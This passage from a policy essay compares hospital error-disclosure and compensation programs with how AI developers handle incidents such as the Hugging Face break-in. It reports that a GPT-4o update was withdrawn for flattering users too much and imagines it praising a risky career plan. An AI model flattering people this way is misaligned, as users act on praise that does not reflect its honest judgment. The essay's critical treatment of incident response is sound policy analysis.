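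Such protection could also let a careless company escape a penalty by filing a report. Experience with apology laws suggests that legal protection for an admission does little to prevent lawsuits when the injured person gets nothing beyond the admission.

### The hospital's steps, applied to AI

The table shows the nearest equivalents among AI developers in 2026 to the steps of a hospital's communication-and-resolution program.

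| Hospital's step | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Tell the person affected | Voluntary, as when Anthropic told the State Department |
| Investigate | Developers investigate themselves, with no general duty to involve outsiders |
| Apologise | Left to the company |
| Compensate | No known standing program |
| Prevent a recurrence | Developers can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once |

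AI developers are best placed to prevent an error from recurring. A hospital that changes how it labels a drug has to retrain its staff and rely on them to remember, while a developer can quickly replace a faulty model everywhere. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update worldwide after finding that the update made the model too flattering.

But withdrawing a model does not help people who have already acted on its answers. Suppose the flattering version had praised someone's plan to leave a secure job and start a business. The developer would need to tell that person the praise was unreliable, just as a hospital needs to tell a patient about a wrong dose even after fixing the label. A developer that stores conversations could often identify the users most likely to be affected, but only by searching their private messages.

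Investigations are harder to judge. GovAI says the voluntary inquiries into incidents such as the Hugging Face hack found concrete lessons, but thinks their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. Michigan's hospitals also investigated themselves, so self-investigation alone doesn't make the AI inquiries worse. But an injured patient can show the medical records to another doctor or a lawyer, while a user who receives a harmful answer has that answer but usually no access to the model's training or the developer's internal tests.

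Compensation is the largest gap and may matter most, since it is a plausible reason disclosure didn't lead to more claims at Michigan. An AI company would find it hard to copy Michigan's offers. A hospital can ask whether a mistake was reasonable because doctors have accepted standards of care, but AI companies have no comparable standard for how often an assistant may be wrong about tax law. A developer also could not afford to pay for every false answer given to a billion users. It would be easier to start by compensating organisations like Hugging Face, which can show what a break-in cost them and did not choose to use the model that caused it.
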